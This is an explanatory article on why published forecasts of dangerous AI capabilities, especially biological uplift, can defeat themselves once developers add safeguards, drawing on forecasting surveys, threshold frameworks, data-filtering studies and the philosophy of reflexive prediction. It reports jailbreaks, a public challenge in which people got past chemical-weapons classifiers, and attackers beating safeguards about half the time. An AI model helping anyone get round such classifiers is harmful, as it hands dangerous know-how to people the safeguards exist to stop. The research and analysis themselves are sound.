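# Self-defeating forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

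## Capability forecasts, thresholds and safeguards

A self-defeating forecast is one whose publication causes a response that makes it false, when it would otherwise have been true. Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are unusually likely to defeat themselves because the companies that build the models read these forecasts and often have months to act before the forecast date.

Suppose a biosecurity expert publishes a forecast giving an 80% chance that the model a company releases next year will help people with little training make a dangerous pathogen. In response, the company trains the model to decline questions on the subject and adds a filter to block any answers that slip through. A year after the model's release, nobody can find a novice who got useful help from it, so whoever scores the expert's forecasts marks this one wrong.

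There is a decent case that the mark is fair. The expert made a claim about what would happen in the world, which includes safeguards, and a forecaster who knows that companies react to warnings ought to allow for the reaction. But the reaction depends on the number the expert publishes. If the expert had said 5%, the company might have done nothing, and some novices might well have got help from the model. It is also possible that the expert overrated the model, and that it could never have helped anybody, even without a filter. An outsider who knows only that no novice got help cannot tell whether the company averted a real danger or the model was never dangerous.

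If experts lose credibility when companies heed their warnings and the predicted harm doesn't happen, they have a reason to keep quiet or distort their estimates. But if they can always say the harm was avoided because companies listened, their forecasts can never be shown wrong, and nobody should trust their track records.

### Who forecasts AI capabilities

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen. Someone who says 80% expects such events not to happen one time in five, so a single miss proves little. The forecast target is the exact event or quantity being forecast. The expert in the hypothetical did not specify how much help would be given, to how many novices, or who would check.

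In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In a separate scenario, where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. With the same AI, it fell to 0.4%, about a third of that, if AI companies also added protections against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its own rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The panel judged these two measures together, so part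 of the drop is due to the DNA screening.

The experts were less accurate about dates. Most of them thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, a few months after the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them.

Individual analysts also publish forecasts. *AI and biological risk*, a forum post, gives late 2025 as its author's median date for AI systems that can help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons, which is very nearly the claim in the hypothetical. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus gather probabilities from many users and publish the combined figure. Each question has rules, written in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. This decision is called the question's resolution.

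Developers forecast too, though they seldom give a number. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This is an odd forecast, because OpenAI had already tested the model and because "cannot rule out" fits a probability of 10% as well as one of 90%. But it was a public judgement about what a coming model might be able to do, and under OpenAI's own policy such a judgement has consequences.

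### Dangerous capability and uplift

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would substantially help a person cause severe harm, or would let the model cause it alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In biology, the worry is mostly that a model would help a person cause harm. The model cannot do the lab work itself, and much of virology is already in libraries, so a high score on a biology exam does not show whether a person with the model would get further than a person without it.

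That difference is uplift, the amount by which a model improves a person's success at a task over what they could do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting senses of the word. For example, the UK AI Safety Institute tied uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors, while OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

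Measuring how much a model helps a novice requires a baseline for what the novice could do without it. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. An experiment run today would more naturally give the comparison group today's internet. That baseline is more demanding, so the same model may look less dangerous.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a working lab, with safety training but no protocols or teacher. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading chatbots of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together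 approximate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

That result shows no sign of uplift, but with nine finishers in total, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The people with AI did make more partial progress, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the experimenters tracked. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval that still included no effect. The models of mid-2025 seem to have given novices a little help in the lab, but probably not a great deal. Much stronger models have come out since, so the result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI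 now.

Forecasters had expected more participants to finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were in. The median forecast was that 12% would finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy, came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. No developer made these forecasts wrong by reacting to them, because the chatbots in the trial ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally screen requests and answers. The forecasters simply misjudged the outcome, as the expert in the hypothetical may have done.

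The two surveys covered the same subject but different targets, and together they suggest that experts are neither alarmist nor complacent across the board. Experts' forecasts were years too late for a written virology test and several times too high for novices doing lab work.

### Threshold frameworks and the if-then idea

A threshold framework is a developer's published policy that ties stated levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the approach in 2023, explained it for a general audience in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not ready. In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to talk a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction with a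 substantial chance of success. Y requires that a determined user reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and that terrorists be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights need protection because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse.

Much of the appeal is that people can support the scheme without agreeing on when, or whether, the capability will arrive. Someone who expects it within a year can sign up in the hope of getting safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than some testing. The scheme also gives a developer a reason to forecast, because if staff expect the capability in two years, they know how long they have to build the protections.

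Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of such policies across the industry. OpenAI issued version 2 of its framework in April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

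Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which came into effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain and deploy such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. Anthropic pairs this threshold with protections that include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security for the model weights.

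That wording includes no number. "Significantly" could mean a doubling of a novice's chances or a tenfold increase, so a forecaster predicting when a model will cross the threshold is partly predicting how Anthropic's staff will read the word. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February, it wrote that capability levels set in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were released before the trials finished. In such cases the company put the safeguards in place as a precaution.

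A framework's trigger is the finding or expectation that brings its safeguards into force. If an expectation is enough, a company can act on a forecast, such as the expert's in the hypothetical, before anyone has shown that it is right.

### The safeguards

A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce the danger from a model. Many companies and researchers prefer the word "mitigation". Six kinds come up often.

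Data filtering removes hazardous material, such as papers on how to make a virus more transmissible, from a model's training text. Developers use unlearning to try to remove particular knowledge from a model that has already acquired it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Output classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check the main model's answers as it writes them and stop the ones that look dangerous; Anthropic (2026) pairs them with classifiers that check the user's request. Access limits restrict who may use a model, or who may use it with some protections loosened, as when a company vets a vaccine laboratory before relaxing the filters for its staff. Pausing means stopping a model's training or holding back its release. OpenAI commits to halting further development at its highest threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

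Filtering virology out of the training data may make a model less capable in that field, while a classifier leaves the model's capabilities unchanged and blocks some of its answers from reaching users. A warning that leads a company to add a classifier may therefore make a forecast about what users can get from the model wrong, while a forecast about what the model can do remains accurate.

### The Brier score

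Forecasters most often score their forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a forecast that was certain and wrong.

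The expert said 80%, and no novice got help. The score is

$$(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64,$$

which is a bad one. Answering 50% to every question, out of plain ignorance, earns 0.25 each time. The formula has two inputs, the probability and the outcome, and the reason for the outcome is not among them. The expert gets 0.64 if the company's filter held back a model that could have taught a novice to make a pathogen, and also gets 0.64 if the model never knew how.

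## When a forecast defeats itself

An expert's warning defeats itself only if publishing it causes a company to respond, the response changes what the expert forecast, and the forecast would have been true without the response. A filter that held back a dangerous model is not enough to show all three.

Suppose the expert forecasts that the new model, with no filter on it, will outscore most virologists on a written exam. The company reads the forecast and adds a filter. Outside testers then switch the filter off, give the model the exam, and find that it outscores most virologists. The forecast came true even though it prompted the company to add a safeguard, because it was about the model without a filter.

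Now suppose the expert forecasts that at least 30 in every 100 novices who try a dangerous lab task with the model's help will complete it. The company adds a filter because of the forecast, and 5 in 100 succeed instead of the 15 who would have without it. The forecast would have been too high even without the filter, which made the error larger by cutting successes by two thirds. Virologists overshot by even more when they forecast the results of the 2025 laboratory trial.

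It is usually much harder to establish that publication caused the response.

### When tests cause both the forecast and the safeguards

Suppose that in March the company's testers find that an unfinished model can coach a novice through several steps of making a virus. Managers order a filter that week. An outside biologist hears about the results and in May publishes a forecast that the model will help novices once it is released. The company releases the model in October with the filter on, and no novice gets any help from it.

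The managers would have ordered the filter even if the biologist had said nothing, though to anyone following the news it looks as if the company heeded a warning. The test results led to both the forecast and the filter, and the forecast itself had no effect. The biologist was right about the model but wrong about what users would get from it, because the biologist did not foresee the filter that was already planned.

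The dates settle the question here, but they often won't. If the managers had waited until June to act, after reading the forecast, the tests could still have been their only reason.

Sociologists have the same trouble with beliefs that seem to make themselves true. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), Michael Biggs takes the case of a teacher who expects a pupil to do well. If the pupil then does well, the teacher's encouragement may be the reason, or the teacher may have noticed real talent. Biggs separates the two by asking what would have happened if the teacher had believed something else about the same pupil. In the biologist's case, the question is whether the company would still have added the filter if the March test results had been the same but nothing had been published in May.

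Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers look for substitutes. The best is an experiment. Biggs describes one in which psychologists picked pupils at random, told their teachers that these children had unusual potential, and compared their results with their classmates' at the end of the year. Where experiments are impossible, statistics can help. Economic historians have checked whether a bank's finances and outside shocks were enough to predict its failure, and have treated panic as a plausible cause only where those factors did not predict the failure. One could likewise check whether companies' test results are enough to predict their safeguards, without using published forecasts. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and much of what they find in testing stays private, so there is little data.

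Records from inside the company would be better evidence, because they might show when managers approved the filter and whether the managers mentioned the forecast. A comparison with an equally worrying model that no outsider had warned about would also help. If the company added the same filter to that model, the warning probably made little difference.

Publishing a forecast is especially easy to mistake for the cause of safeguards when the developer made the forecast itself. For Astra, OpenAI's own tests are at least as plausible a cause of any safeguards as its public announcement. A company might also make a forecast internally, act on it, and publish the forecast and the safeguards on the same day. The safeguards would then be a response to the forecast but not to its publication.

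Publication can also be a partial cause of a response. It may lead a developer to add a filter three months sooner, or convince an executive whom the testers had failed to persuade. In such cases it makes more sense to ask how much publication raised the chance of a response than whether it was "the" cause.

### From bank runs to reflexive predictions

A forecast defeats itself when it changes people's behaviour so much that what it predicts does not happen. Merton (1948) called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. The best-known example of a forecast that changes its own outcome comes from the same paper, but there the forecast makes itself true. A fictional bank in 1932 was sound until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Depositors rushed to take their money out, and the bank failed.

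Merton thought both kinds were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. But nobody can move the comet, and a prediction about a physical object can defeat itself if people can act on the object. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the prediction and invents a technology that can. A forecast about an AI model is similar, except that its readers built the model and can change it much more easily than they could move an asteroid.

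The philosopher Roger Buck tried to define the idea in 1963, under the name "reflexive predictions". His standard case, which Harel quotes, is an economist who foresees a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut never comes. Buck set four conditions for a reflexive prediction. First, its truth or falsity would have been different with a different publication status, for example if it had stayed private. Second, its actual publication status was necessary for the people involved to hold the relevant beliefs. Third, people believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have if they had heard it. Fourth, something about its publication or the consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected by somebody concerned.

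Buck's comparison with a private forecast already rules out the biologist's case, because the company would have added the filter even if the forecast had never been published. The requirement of surprise is harder to defend for AI. People often publish warnings about dangerous models because they hope the developer will act, and it isn't abnormal for the developer to do so.

George Romanos criticised Buck's account in 1973 and replaced it with a single test of whether the way someone words and spreads a prediction is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. This test drops the requirements about belief and surprise. Kopec (2011) pointed out in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* that Romanos took a causal factor to be something sufficient to bring the event about, but publication can be sufficient for an event that would have happened anyway. If the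 bank was going to collapse without the rumour, the rumour did not fulfil itself. Kopec therefore required publication to switch the prediction from true to false, or from false to true.

That is still too strict for most real cases, because a response seldom makes an event certain or impossible. Kopec describes an election in which Smith leads by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Smith loses only if all ten coins favour Jones, a chance of about one in a thousand. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Jones is now almost certain to win, though Smith could still win. Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event. Warnings about AI are nearly always of this weaker kind, since users sometimes find ways round a filter.

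Another dispute is whether someone must believe a forecast for it to defeat itself. Harel thinks so, and objects that Romanos's test lets in accidents. For example, a scientist's prediction of how many newspaper stories about science will appear next month might itself become a news story and so spoil the count, although no editor had any view on whether it was right. The question matters more for AI, where a company might think the expert badly mistaken and still add a filter to avoid bad press. On Harel's account, that is not self-defeat. But if the aim is to judge the expert fairly, the company's private opinion hardly matters, because publishing the forecast led to the filter, which changed the outcome.

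Harel also wants to avoid claims about what would have happened otherwise, arguing that scientists can never check them. Harel proposes looking instead at the theory behind the forecast. If the economist's theory predicted wheat prices correctly before farmers believed it and incorrectly afterwards, and their belief explains why they planted less, then the theory has become self-defeating. A theory's good record is evidence that a forecast would have been right if people had not acted on it. But forecasters of dangerous capabilities have short records, and each new model differs from the last. The proposal also doesn't really avoid claims about what would have happened otherwise, because saying that farmers' belief explains their planting already implies something about what they would have done without it.

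Harel's real-world example of a self-defeating forecast is the snow leopard. Some decades ago, many scientists expected the species to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups stepped in, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped listing it as endangered. Harel calls this a clear case, but that depends on whether the leopards would have died out without help. This is hard to establish because successful precautions can make a danger look smaller than it was, which is known as the preparedness paradox.

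### Response functions and fixed points

If publishing a forecast changes the outcome, the forecaster can allow for the audience's reaction and publish an adjusted number. But the audience reacts to that number too, so it needs another adjustment, and so on without end. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani recalled in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to Buck, that this regress had led people to think correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

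In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani treated the audience's reaction to a forecast as another variable in the equations. Herbert Simon made the same argument for election polls that year. A forecaster who knows how people will react to every possible number can look for one that will still be right after they react.

When a forecaster publishes a probability p for an event, the response function f gives the event's true probability after publication, f(p). A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty, because a forecaster who publishes one still believes it after taking its effects into account.

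Take a model that carries a 0.6 risk of some harmful event without safeguards and a 0.1 risk with them. Suppose the company takes published forecasts seriously in a gradual way, so that the chance of its adding safeguards equals the published number p. The true risk is then

$$f(p) = 0.6(1-p) + 0.1p = 0.6 - 0.5p.$$

An expert who ignores the company's reaction publishes 0.6. That gives a 60% chance of safeguards, which brings the true risk down to 0.3. The forecast was right about the unprotected model and has defeated itself. If the expert corrects it to 0.3, the company relaxes and the risk goes up to 0.45. Publishing 0.45 brings it to 0.375, and publishing 0.375 brings it to about 0.41. In this example the regress closes in on an answer, which the expert can find at once by setting f(p) equal to p:

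$$p = 0.6 - 0.5p, \qquad p = 0.4.$$

If the expert publishes a forecast of 0.4, the chance of safeguards is 40% and the risk is 0.4. The forecast is correct, but a different one would have a better expected Brier score.

If the March results alone have already made the filter certain, the response function f is flat, because the true risk is 0.1 whatever anyone publishes. If publication is a partial cause, f slopes slightly downward. For example, if the tests alone give an 80% chance of safeguards and publishing a forecast of p adds 0.2p to that chance, then f(p) = 0.2 − 0.1p. When an expert publishes 0.6, the true risk is 0.14. Of the 46-point fall from 60% to 14%, the tests account for 40 points and publication for six.

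A forecast p defeats itself if it differs from f(p), the probability it leads to, but would have been right without the response, as 0.6 would have been. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a self-defeating prophecy as one that causes itself to be incorrect, but its formal definition requires only that f(p) ≠ p. That definition also covers a forecast of a 90% chance of heads on a fair coin, even if everyone ignores it.

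### Why a sharp threshold is different

Now change only the company's rule. It adds safeguards whenever the published forecast is at least 0.3, and otherwise does nothing.

| Published forecast p | True risk, gradual response | True risk, threshold at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.1 |

With the threshold at 0.3, no forecast matches the risk that results from it. Any forecast below 0.3 leaves the risk at 0.6, and any forecast of 0.3 or more lowers it to 0.1. An expert who keeps correcting the forecast to match the risk will alternate between 0.6 and 0.1 forever. The most accurate forecast is 0.3, which is still 20 percentage points too high.

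The two rules differ in continuity. On a graph with the published forecast p on the horizontal axis and the true risk on the vertical axis, a forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the two are equal. The true risk must lie between 0 and 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. A curve without breaks therefore has to meet the diagonal somewhere. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, on which Grunberg and Modigliani relied. The threshold puts a break in the curve at 0.3, where it drops from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

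A break means a fixed point is no longer guaranteed, but one may still exist. If the company added safeguards for any forecast of 0.05 or more, the expert could publish 0.1 and be right. If it waited for 0.7, the expert could publish 0.6 and be right, because the company would do nothing. No forecast can be correct when the threshold is above 0.1, the risk with safeguards, and no higher than 0.6, the risk without them. Unfortunately, a sensible company would put the threshold in this range, because a lower one would require safeguards even for a risk they cannot reduce further, and a higher one would never trigger them.

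Boeken and colleagues give a starker example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works, every possible forecast is wrong. To avoid this, they propose publishing one probability for each response officials might make.

Economists have disagreed about how often a correct public forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies there may be none, unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most self-defeating cases there is at least one in principle. Harel collects objections to the assumption of continuity. Shoppers treat $40 as a barrier but not $39, so demand jumps at $40, and pollsters round their figures. Rounding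 seems a minor worry for risk forecasts. If the correct number is 0.41 and the expert publishes 0.4, the error will be small unless f is very steep. A jump in f from 0.6 to 0.1 would be a more serious problem.

Uncertainty about the threshold can smooth out the jump. Oesterheld and colleagues average f over whatever the forecaster is unsure of. Suppose the expert knows only that the company's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. In that range f(p) = 1.1 − 2.5p, and a forecast of about 0.314 is correct, with a 57% chance of safeguards. The gradual rule is what the expert would face if the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The vague wording of real thresholds may therefore make it possible to publish a correct forecast, but the forecast is correct only given what the expert knows. If the managers have already settled on 0.3, publishing 0.314 makes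 safeguards certain.

Even when a correct number exists, the expert may not find it. With the threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, an expert who starts at 0.3 and keeps correcting the forecast gets 0.35, then 0.225, then about 0.54, and after that swings between 0.1 and 0.6. The expert can reach 0.314 only by knowing f. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, raises this objection to the original theorem, which requires forecasters to know even how far the public will believe them. Harel argues that when people react with real creativity, as the engineer did to the asteroid, nobody can write down f at all. That seems too strong for probabilities, because an expert can put a 20% chance on the company inventing a new safeguard without knowing what it will be.

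A sharp threshold can make a correct public forecast impossible even if everyone at the company means well. Grunberg and Modigliani accepted that correct public prediction is impossible when the audience wants to prove the forecaster wrong, and compared such an audience to someone matching coins against an opponent who has to show first. An AI company, by contrast, mostly wants to avoid the harm. To spite an expert who had published 5%, it would have to make its own model more dangerous.

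### Self-fulfilling forecasts and training text

A self-fulfilling forecast raises the chance of what it predicts, so its response function slopes upwards. Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank-run example in which a newspaper could correctly publish a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run. All three are fixed points, with very different consequences for the bank. A response function that only slopes downwards has at most one fixed point, because a falling curve can cross the diagonal only once.

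Publishing a forecast can both lower and raise the risk it describes. A warning that a coming model will help people make pathogens may lead the model's developer to add a filter, but it may also lead a would-be attacker to try the model. The function f combines the two effects, and the forecast defeats itself only if the filter lowers the risk by more than the attacker's interest raises it.

Forecasts can also affect the models themselves. Developers train models on huge amounts of published text, which may include predictions about what AI will do, and a model might come to behave more like the systems those predictions describe. The forecasts would then tend to fulfil themselves, and unlike a heeded warning, they would do so without anyone at the company reading them and deciding to act. Buck argued about a related case with the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, whose example was a missile that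 changes course after a computer predicts a miss. Buck replied that the missile was obeying instructions, not acting on a belief. Whether a language model has beliefs in Buck's sense is an open question, but the developer's staff do, and their decision to add safeguards can make a warning defeat itself.

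## What is being forecast, and which safeguards can make it false

A safeguard can make a forecast false only if it changes the thing the forecast was about. "The next model will help novices build a bioweapon" can be a forecast about any of four things.

The forecast may be about underlying capability, which is what the model can do when nobody has trained it to refuse and no filter blocks its answers. Testers could check that by giving novices an unprotected version. It may be about deployed behaviour, which is what novices can get from the released system. It may predict that the developer will announce that the model has met a threshold in its framework. Or it may predict harm in the world, which would require somebody to use the model to make a weapon, and perhaps to kill people with it.

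A forecast about a single model can be true in some of these senses and false in others. Suppose a model could coach a novice through the work if it had no safeguards. The developer announces that the model has met the biology threshold, then releases it with filters that work, so no novice gets help and nobody is harmed. The forecast was right if the expert meant the capability or the announcement, but wrong if the expert meant the behaviour or the harm.

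What a forecast predicts can also change as people repeat it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a blog post from June 2025, said the company expected upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, a level in its own framework. This is a forecast about capability, but because OpenAI does the measuring, it is close to a forecast of OpenAI's own announcement. On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) told readers that the models would "head into a higher level of risk". Two days later, a news story by Jackson (2025) carried the headline *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, which many people would read as a prediction about what users will do. If safeguards then keep novices from getting any help, the headline looks alarmist, but OpenAI's forecast can still be true.

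The choice of verb also matters. *AI and biological risk* forecasts that AIs "can support human novices" by late 2025. "Can" suggests capability, but a reader might well take it to mean that novices will get this support from a product on sale. If the developer adds a filter, the second claim can become false while the first remains true.

Developers have reason to be more exact, because their frameworks attach different duties to different findings. OpenAI judges whether a model reaches a capability threshold separately from how likely the model is to cause severe harm with its safeguards on. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) likewise treats the company's threshold as a test of what a model is able to do. Adding a classifier does not remove the ability, so a model can be over the threshold and still be fit to release.

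OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, distinguishes a risk score before safeguards from a score after them, under an earlier version of the company's framework. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below. Anyone forecasting that OpenAI would score its next model "High" needed to say which score they meant, because refusal training could lower the score after safeguards without changing the score before them.

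*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts forecast both capability and harm. The arrival of o3 showed that most of the experts' dates for one capability were too late, but it did not show whether their estimates of harm were too high or too low.

### Safeguards that leave the capability in place

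Refusal training alters a model's weights, but it mainly changes how the model responds to requests and has much less effect on what it is able to answer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) groups it with output filters and classifiers, which restrict a model's outputs but leave the underlying capability intact.

Developers can therefore measure the effect of these safeguards by comparing the protected system with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic did this after a public challenge in which people tried to get a model protected by an early set of classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four managed all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. The answers that passed were usually less detailed than the helpful-only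 model's, with a lower average score on seven of the eight questions. Anthropic thinks this is largely because people moved on as soon as they had passed a question. It also warns that the classifiers in its products are smaller than those in the challenge and may be easier to bypass.

None of this affects a forecast about the helpful-only model. Whether a forecast about deployed behaviour is false depends on which users the forecaster had in mind. The classifiers made the forecast false if it was that a typical member of the public would get all eight answers, but not if it was that somebody would.

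Refusals alone may not do even that much. Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift*, a study of novices working on biosecurity problems at a computer, reports no sign that refusals made a meaningful difference, and novices with AI beat trained experts on several of the tests. According to a November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

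An access limit restricts who can use a model without changing the model or its answers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, OpenAI released a model for biologists only to customers it considered qualified, including Amgen and Moderna. Novices without an account get no help from such a model, however much it can help Moderna's scientists. Anthropic also lets some users work without its real-time classifiers after checking who they are. Deployed behaviour therefore differs between groups of users, and forecasters have to specify which group a forecast covers.

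If the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, all three safeguards lose most of their effect, and people can then use nearly all of the model's underlying capability.

### Data filtering and matched models

Data filtering acts before the model has the capability. Researchers measure its effect by training two models from scratch in the same way, one with the hazardous text and one without it, and giving both the same tests. If the filtered model does worse on hazardous questions and equally well on everything else, the filter is very probably the reason. When a company heeds a warning, outsiders usually can't see what the model would have been like if the company had done nothing. Here the unfiltered model shows them, but the comparison can't show whether the warning led to the filter.

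O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a set of matched models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, a program removed any document with at least two terms from a list of biology keywords. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% of those in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the smaller set and restored many of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

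The models then answered questions from a public test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test is flawed because somebody can get 46% right by always picking the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, filtering lowered scores by less than the best safeguards the researchers applied after training. They saw no loss of general knowledge.

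Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models with and without it. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That looks tiny, but guessing alone would score 25%, so the filtered model kept

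$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67$$

of the other model's lead over guessing. The filter removed the remaining third, with no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose. It wasn't easy to find a good filter, though. The classifier that did best at spotting hazardous documents written for the purpose made things slightly worse when the researchers added it as a second stage on real training data.

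Both experiments show that filtering can lower underlying capability, but neither began with a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models at about 50% on the original test, barely above the score from always picking the longest answer, and Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing. The claim that filtering could prevent a model from teaching a novice to make a pathogen, when it otherwise would have, is an extrapolation from these results.

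Later work gives some support for the extrapolation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove their medical knowledge. They chose medicine because models of that size are too weak to be tested for dangerous skills. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering. Both effects grew with model size, and Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening up to 5 billion parameters, which is still small for a commercial model.

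O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for capabilities that depend on precise facts from a small share of the training text. When other researchers filtered out toxic writing, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. A company warned about virology may be able to solve the problem by filtering, but a warning that a model will comply too readily with harmful requests probably needs a different response.

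A developer can report "data filtering" without having removed anything relevant to dangerous capabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and explicit content, but leaves filters aimed at individual harms for future training. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained in the same article that AI companies reveal very little about how they filter.

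### What filtering costs and how long it lasts

Filtering can remove harmless knowledge along with the hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body, notes that facts about pathogens also help people develop vaccines. Classifiers also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that at one setting the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

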